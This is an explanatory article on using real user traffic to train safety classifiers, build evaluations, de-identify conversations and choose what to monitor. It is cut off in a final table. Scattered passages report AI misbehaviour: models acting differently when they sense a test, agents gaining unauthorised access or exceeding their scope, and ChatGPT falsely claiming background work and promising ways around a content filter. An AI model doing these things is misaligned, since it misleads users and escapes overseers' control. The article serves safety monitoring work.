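# Using production traffic to improve safety classifiers and build realistic evaluations of AI models

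## What production traffic can teach a safety team

Production traffic is the conversations and agent sessions that real users have with a deployed AI model. In an agent session, the model works through a task over many steps, running commands or searching the web. Companies that run large language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, study this traffic to find where their safeguards fail. They use it to retrain the systems that detect misuse, to build tests of new models, and to decide which kinds of harm to watch for. Much of the method exists because nearly all of the conversations are harmless and many contain private matters.

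### What stands between a user and a model

Developers put several barriers between a malicious user and a harmful answer. In a September 2026 post about its Astra model, OpenAI listed its barriers as refusals the model learns in training, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses much the same barriers, and its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them in more detail.

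Anthropic's safeguards staff start at the training stage, working with the teams that fine-tune Claude (adjust its behaviour by further training) to settle which requests it should decline. They also try to keep it from declining too many. They worked with advice from ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should answer people who mention self-harm, for whom a flat refusal can be the wrong response.

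Some harmful requests get past the model's training, so developers add misuse classifiers. These models score a prompt or an exchange for a kind of harmful use, so that the system can block it, escalate it or send it for review. Anthropic runs several at once, each for a particular harm. When one fires, the system may add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. With Claude Fable 5, when a biology classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology.

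A classifier produces a false positive when it flags a harmless exchange and a false negative when it misses a harmful one. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users but judged that a missed case could be catastrophic. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). That figure measures how often the classifier fires. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use content, but did not report how much of that content it misses.

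Later review happens after the model has replied and can cover more than one exchange, so it can help catch attackers who split an operation into requests that each look innocent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. To catch such patterns, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, a technique it calls hierarchical summarisation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, right after each reply, for a short assessment of whether the conversation involves a harmful request. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier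 flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. Because these figures compare the assessments with another classifier, harm that both systems miss does not lower them. The assessments are used in later review and don't block anything on their own. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025.

The remaining part of the system is the set of evaluations run before release. An evaluation is a set of prompts or scenarios with a method for judging the replies. Often a grader, a language model with written instructions for labelling responses, judges the replies, and people check its work. Anthropic's evaluations cover clear violations of its usage policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Long conversations need their own tests because a model may refuse a request at first and grant it several turns later. Business Standard's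 *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic's research in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an effort to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner.

### Counting mistakes when harm is rare

How useful a classifier is depends heavily on how rare its target is. The base rate is the share of all traffic that truly belongs to a harmful category. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. The false positive rate, which people easily confuse with the flag rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then:

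flag rate = *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

OpenAI's early work on moderation provides real base rates. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled contained hateful content involving threats. At that rate, 10 million prompts would include 1,700 cases. A hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would find 1,530 of them and miss 170. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless prompts, so its precision would be about 13%. Its flag rate would be 0.115%, nearly seven times the base rate.

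The same illustrative classifier looks much better on a more common harm. Markov and colleagues also found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and sexual content in 1.49% of a random sample.

| Category | Base rate | Harmful prompts in 10 million | Found at 90% recall | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening hate | 0.017% | 1,700 | 1,530 | 9,998 | 13% |
| Self-harm | 0.04% | 4,000 | 3,600 | 9,996 | 26% |
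| Sexual content | 1.49% | 149,000 | 134,100 | 9,851 | 93% |

When a harm is rare, improving recall does little for precision. If the classifier caught every case of threatening hate, precision would rise only from 13% to about 15%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 60%. Whether 13% is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If people review flags later, 10,000 mistaken flags take up reviewers' time, but a priority score can put the worst cases first. If flags block responses in real time, the same mistakes leave 10,000 people without an answer to a reasonable question.

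The base rate is hard to estimate precisely. In the random-sampling arm of a training experiment, Markov and colleagues found threatening hate in 0.03% of prompts, nearly twice their other figure of 0.017%. That arm drew about 6,000 prompts over three rounds, so 0.03% would be about two prompts. Recall is even harder to measure, because a team has to find the harmful items that its classifier did not flag. At a base rate of 0.017%, people would have to label nearly 600,000 random prompts to find 100 true cases.

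Some categories are even rarer. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The company later had a Claude model search the roughly 133 million exchanges from that period. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. The result gives an idea of how much text a team may have to search to find a few relevant conversations, but it does not give a base rate for ordinary users, because contractors are not the general public.

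### Why invented examples fall short

Because real cases are so rare, developers write examples themselves or have language models write them, but the results differ from what users send. Markov and colleagues found that prompts from OpenAI's users were usually much longer than the texts in public datasets, many of which came from Wikipedia or Twitter. User prompts also often contained "few-shot" examples, which are worked samples of the task placed before the actual request. These differences led to odd errors. One version of the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" character, probably because much of its hateful training material consisted of short tweets.

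Distribution shift is the general term for a difference like this between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it later receives. The OpenAI team measured its effect by training three versions of their classifier and testing them all on real prompts. They trained the first on about 90,000 public examples, the second on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled production prompts. They scored each version by the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises precision across all levels of recall. The score for threatening hate rose from 0.393 to 0.570 to 0.851, and the score for self-harm rose from 0.063 to 0.086 to 0.621. For extremely graphic violence, adding synthetic examples lowered the score from 0.165 to 0.093, and adding production prompts then raised it to 0.443.

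The third version had more data as well as more realistic data, so quantity may explain part of its lead. But the synthetic batch was the larger of the two additions. The team had designed that batch mainly to correct errors on hateful content, so self-harm is a somewhat unfair test of it. But the real prompts brought the larger gain even on threatening hate.

Synthetic data can also make a finished classifier look better than it is. Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and tested it on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, with an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, whereas conversations about nuclear weapons are rare in real traffic. If the set held 400 prompts, about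 110 were harmless, and flagging none of them is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to nearly 3%. On live traffic, the classifier flagged conversations about news from the Middle East that hierarchical summarisation later identified as harmless. Anthropic said that the classifier still performed well on real conversations, but did not publish a rate.

Tests of the model itself have similar weaknesses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual suites of handwritten, synthetic or deliberately difficult prompts may cover too few of the uses that provoke misbehaviour. Such prompts are also unrepresentative of what users send, so a model's failure rate on them is a poor guide to its rate after release. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.

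Synthetic data is still useful. A team starting on a new category may have no real examples, and for the gravest harms it would not want to wait for them. Anthropic trained its real-time classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on synthetic prompts and replies. Synthetic prompts also suited the nuclear project because the government could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

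### Three uses of real conversations

Retraining a misuse classifier is the most direct use of traffic. Real conversations contain the classifier's actual mistakes, including ones nobody anticipated. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that groups conversations by topic and lets analysts see only the groups. By comparing those groups with its classifiers' decisions, Anthropic found that the classifiers sometimes missed violating content when a user asked for a translation. The classifiers also wrongly flagged some job seekers asking for CV advice and some Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. Once people have labelled such cases correctly, the team can use them in the next round of training. Because a random sample contains few harmful prompts, teams also rely on active learning, using the current classifier to select the examples that people label next.

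A team can also build evaluations from traffic. One way is to collect real prompts that earlier models answered badly and test each new model on them, which works well for checking known weaknesses. Another is deployment simulation, in which the team replays a representative sample of past conversations with an unreleased model and grades its new replies. Because the sample is representative, the team can also use it to estimate how often a fault will occur once the model is in use.

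Production traffic can also help a safety team decide what to monitor. A team has to name a harm before it can build an evaluation or classifier for it, but grouping traffic can reveal harms that nobody had named. In September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to generate spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so analysts could see the violation only by looking across accounts. Anthropic then removed the network.

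### Misuse that has not happened yet

Safeguards must also handle behavior that has not yet appeared in production traffic. Part of the difficulty is that even a large sample can miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

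A larger sample would not solve the rest of the problem, because people can attempt new things with a more capable model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The reason may be better safeguards, the models' shorter time in use, or misuse that went unnoticed. Whatever the reason, the published record contains little evidence of how an attacker would use the strongest models.

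A company can detect known child sexual abuse material by matching an uploaded image's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, against a database. Detecting new material requires a classifier that can generalise from old examples. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 12,614 reports based on hash matches and 2,018 based on its classifier for new material. Those counts do not show how much new material the classifier missed. Misuse of language models rarely repeats as exactly as a copied image does, so detecting it depends almost entirely on classifiers that can generalise. A classifier that fits past misuse too closely will miss the next variant, and the threat actors Anthropic describes keep testing its safeguards for ways around them.

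## Choosing which conversations may be used and removing identities

A safety team may not use every conversation for every purpose. The company's terms set different limits on counting topics across millions of chats, testing an unreleased model, training a new one and acting against a single account. The team also has to remove identities, and every precaution changes which conversations it can learn from.

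### What users' settings permit

Companies have the most freedom to use conversations when they enforce their own rules. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lets the company monitor any content on its services to prevent misuse. The policy lists this purpose separately from training, which users can refuse. It also lets OpenAI analyse aggregated or de-identified data for research and to see how people use its products. De-identification means removing account links and personal details from a conversation so that nobody can readily tie it to a person.

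OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations, and on their tasks in its coding agent Codex, unless they opt out. It may train on data from business accounts and the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own software, only if the customer opts in. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that if an individual who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation.

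Anthropic offers a similar setting. When a user turns it off, Anthropic stops using their old and new chats in future training, but does not remove them from models it has already trained. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic privacy policy*, a third-party summary, suggests that even when the setting is off, Anthropic may use chats that its systems flag for safety review, or that users report, to improve its models. These chats would help a team correct false positives, but not false negatives from users who have refused training.

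OpenAI applied users' choices about training data to evaluation as well. In their main experiments, Williams and colleagues replayed only conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models.

### How long conversations last and who reads them

A team can study only the conversations the company has kept. OpenAI may keep a Temporary Chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. It removes ordinary chats from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes them, unless it needs them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and unlinked them from the account. It may also keep content longer if it has banned the content or the associated account for breaking its rules.

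How long Anthropic keeps a chat depends on whether the user allows training. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) extended retention to five years for new or resumed chats from users who do. For everyone else, retention is up to 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data*. If the automated safety systems flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

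These retention limits make older data less representative. After a year, Anthropic would still have most chats from users who allow training, but little from users who refuse except the chats its classifiers flagged. Harmful chats from the second group that the classifiers missed would be gone, so a team that wants to study them has to do so within a month.

Only a few people are allowed to read the raw text. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors see user content only to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve its models if the user has not opted out. It requires them to take privacy training first and logs each access. At Anthropic, a small number of Trust and Safety staff may read conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy, in a secure environment.

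### Taking identities out of a transcript

The easier part of removing identities is cutting the link between a chat and the user's account. When a user rates a chat, Anthropic separates it from the user's ID before using it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*. This protects the user, but once OpenAI has de-identified a chat and detached it from an account, deleting the original no longer removes that copy. The safety team also can't see when one person has made the same request forty times in slightly different words.

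Companies differ on whether they may link de-identified data back to users. OpenAI promises not to do this unless the law requires it. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic keeps the ability to re-identify flagged content so that it can enforce its terms.

Identifiers in the text itself are harder to remove. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The team first ran every transcript through Presidio, which detects names, phone numbers and other identifiers, and Faker, which generates made-up replacements. Eight researchers then read the excerpts they hoped to publish to find identifiers the software had missed, which they removed or changed. The published excerpts contain 12,591 messages, about 3% of a collection of 391,562.

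The researchers limited each excerpt to 20 messages because they concluded that longer ones would be infeasible to de-identify reliably and would cost much more to run. This was a practical judgement based on their experience, and they did not measure how often an outsider could identify a participant.

Long conversations are hard to anonymise because ordinary details can identify a person when combined. Software can recognise a surname or an email address, but a long conversation also contains details such as a job, an illness, a divorce and the year of a house move. Suppose a user in a city of one million people mentions three unrelated facts, each true of one resident in 100. On average, only one resident fits all three. Each further message may add another such fact, and a reviewer has to remember all of them to notice the combination.

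Removing names might also make a conversation look artificial, which would matter if models behave differently in conversations that look like tests. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real traffic or evaluations, and it labeled only 5.38% of de-identified production chats as evaluations. These errors mostly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Automatic removal of identifiers therefore did not make most chats look like tests, but the effect of masking alone is unknown because OpenAI removed the identifiers before the work began, leaving no unmasked version for comparison.

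### How Clio summarises traffic without showing it

For many questions, nobody needs to read a transcript at all. Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic, works as follows:

1. Clio takes a sample of conversations and extracts "facets" from each, such as its language, its number of turns and what the user wanted. A simple program can count the turns, and a small Claude model works out the rest.
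2. The small model summarises the user's request in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details and all proper nouns.
3. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that lies close to the lists for similar summaries. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the summaries into clusters around central points.
4. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few accounts or too few conversations.
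5. A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from each cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it. It writes a title and a short description that set the cluster apart, again without private information.
6. A further model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Claude also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to thousands of narrow ones. Anthropic estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations. It has not published how many clusters it uses, because an attacker could use that number to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

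To test Clio's accuracy, reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. Anthropic also ran Clio on invented conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio put 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations in the right broad category, but only 84% of 19,488 concerning ones, which is the more relevant figure for a safety team. Anthropic thinks the score was lower partly because Claude's tendency to avoid such material hurt both the summaries and the invented conversations, and partly because some categories overlapped.

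To test privacy, Anthropic had a model score text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3, the lowest Anthropic accepted, means the text narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. The scale also covers small organisations, so text that names someone's start-up scores 2. About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the summary step, the share fell to about 1.5%. Nearly all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

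This is encouraging, but the last result rests on a small number of clusters. Anthropic's paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations in the text and 25,000 in a table. If clusters held about 100 conversations each, as Anthropic assumed in its cost estimate, there would have been 50 or 250 clusters. Finding no private description among 50 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, and among 250 with a rate of about 1%. The scoring model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but Anthropic made the private examples by inserting fictional details into cluster descriptions, so the test is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy on raw chats. Anthropic also acknowledges that the safeguards could fail together, since similar models perform several of the steps. Clio also doesn't offer a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect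 a result. Anthropic found such guarantees difficult to apply to written descriptions.

The version of Clio that Anthropic uses for enforcement has weaker privacy protections. It omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* contrasts this with the research version, which gives employees no access to raw conversations. The protections differ because a cluster of three accounts is a privacy risk in a study of how people use Claude but may be what an investigator is looking for. Anthropic limits the enforcement version to a small number of staff and does not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

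### Counts, transcripts and rewrites

A team can take three kinds of material from traffic: aggregate counts from tools like Clio, de-identified transcripts that keep the user's own words, and synthetic rewrites, in which a person or a model writes a new conversation that reproduces the relevant feature of a real one.

| Material | What it allows | What it does not allow | Remaining privacy risk |
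|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate counts | Choosing which harms or errors to examine first | Training a classifier or replaying a conversation | A description may expose a small group |
| De-identified transcripts | Labelling, training, replay and estimates of frequency | Following one account over time | Details may identify someone in combination |
| Synthetic rewrites | Training on a known error and publishing examples | Estimating how common an error is | A rewrite may keep a telling detail |

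Suppose a count shows that a classifier has flagged 4,000 harmless requests for CV advice. The team now knows which mistake to fix, but it still needs labelled text to train the classifier. If privacy rules prevent the team from using the real CVs, people can write new ones. Anthropic did something similar when it published an invented list of a Dungeons & Dragons character's combat statistics to illustrate a false positive.

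A few hundred rewrites like that might well correct the error, but they would not correct errors the writer had failed to notice. The writer may also leave out the odd feature of the original that misled the classifier. In OpenAI's moderation experiment, described earlier, real prompts improved the classifier more than synthetic ones did. Where the terms allow it, de-identified transcripts are the better training material, and rewrites can supplement them.

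### What the filters leave out

Each precaution removes some conversations, which may differ from those that remain. The 20-message limit in *DelusionEval* is the clearest example. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the context, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They measured this privately but did not release the longer conversations, so anyone using only the public test will miss the effect.

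Williams and colleagues left out much more. Besides users who had refused training, they excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and every conversation with a file attached. They excluded attachments because their software could not yet process them, and they warn that their rates best describe the traffic that remained. They did not study what misuse the excluded parts contain, but some of it is easy to guess:

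- People with something to hide have an obvious reason to use Temporary Chat or to refuse training.
- The API suits anyone who wants to automate fraud or spam, since a program can send thousands of requests.
- Codex can run commands, so attempts to write or operate malicious software may be more common there.
- Attachments may include stolen records or forged documents. A file can also carry hidden instructions meant to take control of the model.
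- An employee with an Enterprise account may misuse confidential data that outsiders never see.

Suppose the filters remove 30% of traffic, and that harmful requests make up 0.02% of what is left but 0.10% of what they removed. In 10 million conversations, the team would have access to 1,400 harmful ones but not to the other 3,000. The true base rate would be 0.044%, more than twice the team's estimate of 0.02%. A larger sample of the permitted traffic would make the team more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

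Companies can narrow some of these gaps. OpenAI ran a separate experiment on about 120,000 Codex sessions from its own employees. Anthropic excludes API traffic from its published Clio results but runs Clio on some of it for safety investigations. Where a company's classifiers run on both permitted and excluded traffic, it can also compare the flag rates without anyone reading a conversation. If the rate is much higher in the excluded traffic, the team at least knows that its sample is misleading.

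Customers with zero data retention are harder to cover. OpenAI does not keep their prompts or replies after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. It does retain images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for review and reporting, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*. Its existing safeguards for these customers check each interaction separately, but some serious risks appear only across several. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look across interactions while still honouring the zero-retention agreement. OpenAI planned to begin introducing it in September. If the system works, it would help OpenAI catch misuse as it happens, but it would not by itself supply transcripts for training the next classifier.

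## Deciding what to monitor first

A safety team that studies its traffic soon finds more problems than it can monitor. Anthropic sorts the misuse it disrupts into seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance, scams and biological misuse. Each area contains many patterns. A team has to decide which patterns need a classifier, a regular search or a person's time, and which can wait.

### Five things to estimate

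For each pattern, the team can estimate how often it occurs, how bad it is, whether it is growing, how well existing tools catch it, and how uncertain those estimates are. In *Who's in Charge?*, for example, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might give users false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values.

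Researchers applied Clio's methods to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On the scale for false beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations.

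The rate also depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the figure was below 1%. A team with limited review time would therefore find far more cases among the relationship and lifestyle conversations.

Growth is harder to establish. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was partly because users talked more about high-risk topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or better models may have made fewer ordinary errors for users to complain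 about, leaving a larger share of personal conversations among those they rated. A rise like this is a reason to investigate, even though it doesn't yet show that the harm itself is growing.

A team can estimate how well its existing classifiers catch a pattern by measuring how many conversations with that pattern they flag. Anthropic's classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures only approximate recall, because some conversations in each cluster may have been harmless, and Claude may have refused some of the harmful requests that the classifiers missed.

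The team must also check where each classifier runs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that Anthropic revised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons classifiers.

Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty in the 0.076% figure. With 1.5 million conversations, it would give a range of about 0.072% to 0.080%. But the small screening model kept only about 90% of the relevant conversations. If it missed severe false-belief cases at the same rate, the true figure would be about 0.084%, outside that range. The stronger model's ratings add further uncertainty. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's, but an error of one level is enough to confuse a moderate case with a severe one.

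### Why frequency alone buries the worst harms

One simple way to combine the estimates is to multiply the number of daily cases by a severity weight and by the share of cases that existing tools miss. The table does this for four patterns, using invented figures.

| Pattern | Cases a day | Severity weight | Share missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless follow-up questions from the model | 50,000 | 1 | 90% | 45,000 |
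| Translation of banned sexual content | 5,000 | 5 | 30% | 7,500 |
| Messages for romance scams | 500 | 100 | 40% | 20,000 |
| Practical help with a biological weapon | 1 | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 |

The weapons case ranks first by score, even though it ranks last by frequency, behind an annoyance that is 50,000 times as common. Its score depends on the severity weight, which nobody can measure precisely. With a weight of 10,000, the weapons case would score 5,000 and rank last. A team can avoid relying on such an uncertain number by guaranteeing the most serious harms a minimum amount of monitoring, whatever their score.

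Growth and uncertainty can also change the order. If the scams double every month, there will be 4,000 a day after three months, and their score will be 160,000. If the team is unsure whether there is one weapons case a day or five, the weapons score could be as high as 250,000. Narrowing that estimate is more useful than counting follow-up questions more accurately.

Finding rare cases usually takes a targeted search. In 2026, Anthropic searched for incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. It began with about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from testing, training and other internal work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review,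 and the review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The same problem of scale arises in production traffic, although these transcripts did not come from customers. The four incidents involved seven test runs. A random sample of 141,000 of the 481 million transcripts would have had only about a 0.2% chance of including any of those runs.

### Abuse that shows only across accounts

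Anthropic noticed the search-engine spam network described earlier because Clio had grouped many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. Scoring each conversation for severity would not have exposed the network.

Clio also grouped conversations from many accounts that used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic bans such content but does not usually remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were acting together. In another case, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude without permission.

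Several of these networks used formats that could have evaded simple text matching, but Clio still grouped their conversations together. Analysts can colour Clio's map of clusters by three of the ranking criteria: size, growth rate and classifier score. A large, fast-growing cluster with a low classifier score is worth investigating, although it may be a popular prompt or a school assignment. The team should then score the severity of the cluster as a whole, because adding up the scores of hundreds of innocent-looking requests would give a total near zero.

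Anthropic warns that Clio is not useful for rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it works by finding similarities among many conversations.

### Watching elections and new capabilities

Priorities also change when the world or the model changes. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. It had tested the feature before launch but did not expect to have foreseen every risk. It then used Claude to find conversations that involved computer use and ran Clio on a large sample of them. Its safety staff used the results to refine their safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules.

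Anthropic took a similar approach in the months before the 2024 US elections. Claude selected conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation, and Clio grouped them. Most of the clusters Anthropic described were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. When a cluster looked suspicious, staff ran Clio again, read a limited number of conversations and sometimes removed accounts. Anthropic had worried about disinformation campaigns and people impersonating candidates or officials. But most of the activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules also forbid.

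This kind of monitoring can only find problems in the conversations it selects. Someone who wrote misleading posts about a local hospital to influence a vote might never mention the election, so the selection step could miss the conversation.

A team can also compare usage before and after a launch. In a 2026 pilot project, Anthropic used Clio-style analysis to help METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, study about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic chose a period that included a model release so that METR could compare conversations before and after it. Such a comparison can show which activities became more common, but the increase may be partly because the new model attracted different users.

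### Searching where the user's mood worsened

These watches depend on knowing roughly where to look. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes an OpenAI method that starts from users' reactions instead:

1. Reasoning models, which the study calls AI judges, search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood worsened. They use only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.
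2. The judges consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote evidence from the conversation.
3. They group the problems they find into common themes.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In one case, a user who had felt an earthquake asked for its location, and ChatGPT repeatedly insisted on the wrong one. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows. The user, who may have wanted to delete only some cells, lost all their data. It also told one user that it was working in the background, then said hours later that it could not.

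The judges also found misuse, partly by luck. One user wanted ChatGPT to polish a message asking for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because the message described its sender as distressed, and only then identified the possible scam.

Sheahan tested the judges' accuracy on a mix of production conversations and attempts by people to provoke bad behaviour, which together contained more problems than ordinary traffic does. The judges scored severity from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe), and Sheahan compared their scores with labels from human experts. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older o3 model, which did better than the still older o1. The more capable judges scored severity more accurately and had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, mainly because they missed fewer problems.

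A team can use these scores to rank cases but should not use them as the weights in the earlier table. A case that scores 7 may be thousands of times as harmful as one that scores 1, so multiplying by 7 would again give it too little weight.

Monitoring only the conversations in which the user's mood worsens would also miss many violations, even though the violation rate there is twice as high as in other conversations. If these were 5% of all conversations, they would contain only about 10% of all violations. If 1% of the other conversations contained a violation, 98% of those with a worsening mood would contain none.

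The larger problem with searching by users' mood is that a harmful answer may please the user. Sharma and colleagues found that, among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. A search based on mood might therefore miss someone whose delusion Claude has confirmed, even if it finds someone who regrets sending a message Claude wrote.

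Users' mood can be similarly misleading about misuse. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT kept guaranteeing that its prompts would get past another system's content filter, and the user grew frustrated when they failed. If the prompts had worked, the user would have had no reason to complain. OpenAI uses mood only to find conversations worth examining and does not train its models to improve users' mood. Doing so could reward the flattery that Sharma and colleagues found behind many false beliefs.

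### Wider monitoring of agents in 2026

Priorities shifted in 2026 after AI agents acted outside their permitted scope during testing and internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that many safety controls check one action at a time. An agent that works for hours or days can take steps that each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session and alert the user.

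OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal tasks on which the agent had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gave no rates, and the agent may not have repeated the same actions in each replay. The test also covered only kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about.

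Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company added real-time monitoring to its riskiest tests and training, and extended after-the-fact review to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described more urgent work on monitoring at every stage of training. The newsletter thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems.

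These incidents were rare and would have ranked near the bottom by frequency, but they rose in priority because the potential harm was severe and existing monitoring had gaps. The change adds review time, since checking one agent session that lasts for days can take as long as reading dozens of short chats.

### Dividing 1,000 daily reviews

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and its safety team can review 1,000 of them. The team reviews 300 chosen at random, 500 that its classifiers flag for the most serious harms, and 200 from newly appearing clusters. The table shows how many cases of each of three hypothetical patterns the team should expect to read each day.

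| Pattern | Random sample (300) | High-severity flags (500) | New clusters (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
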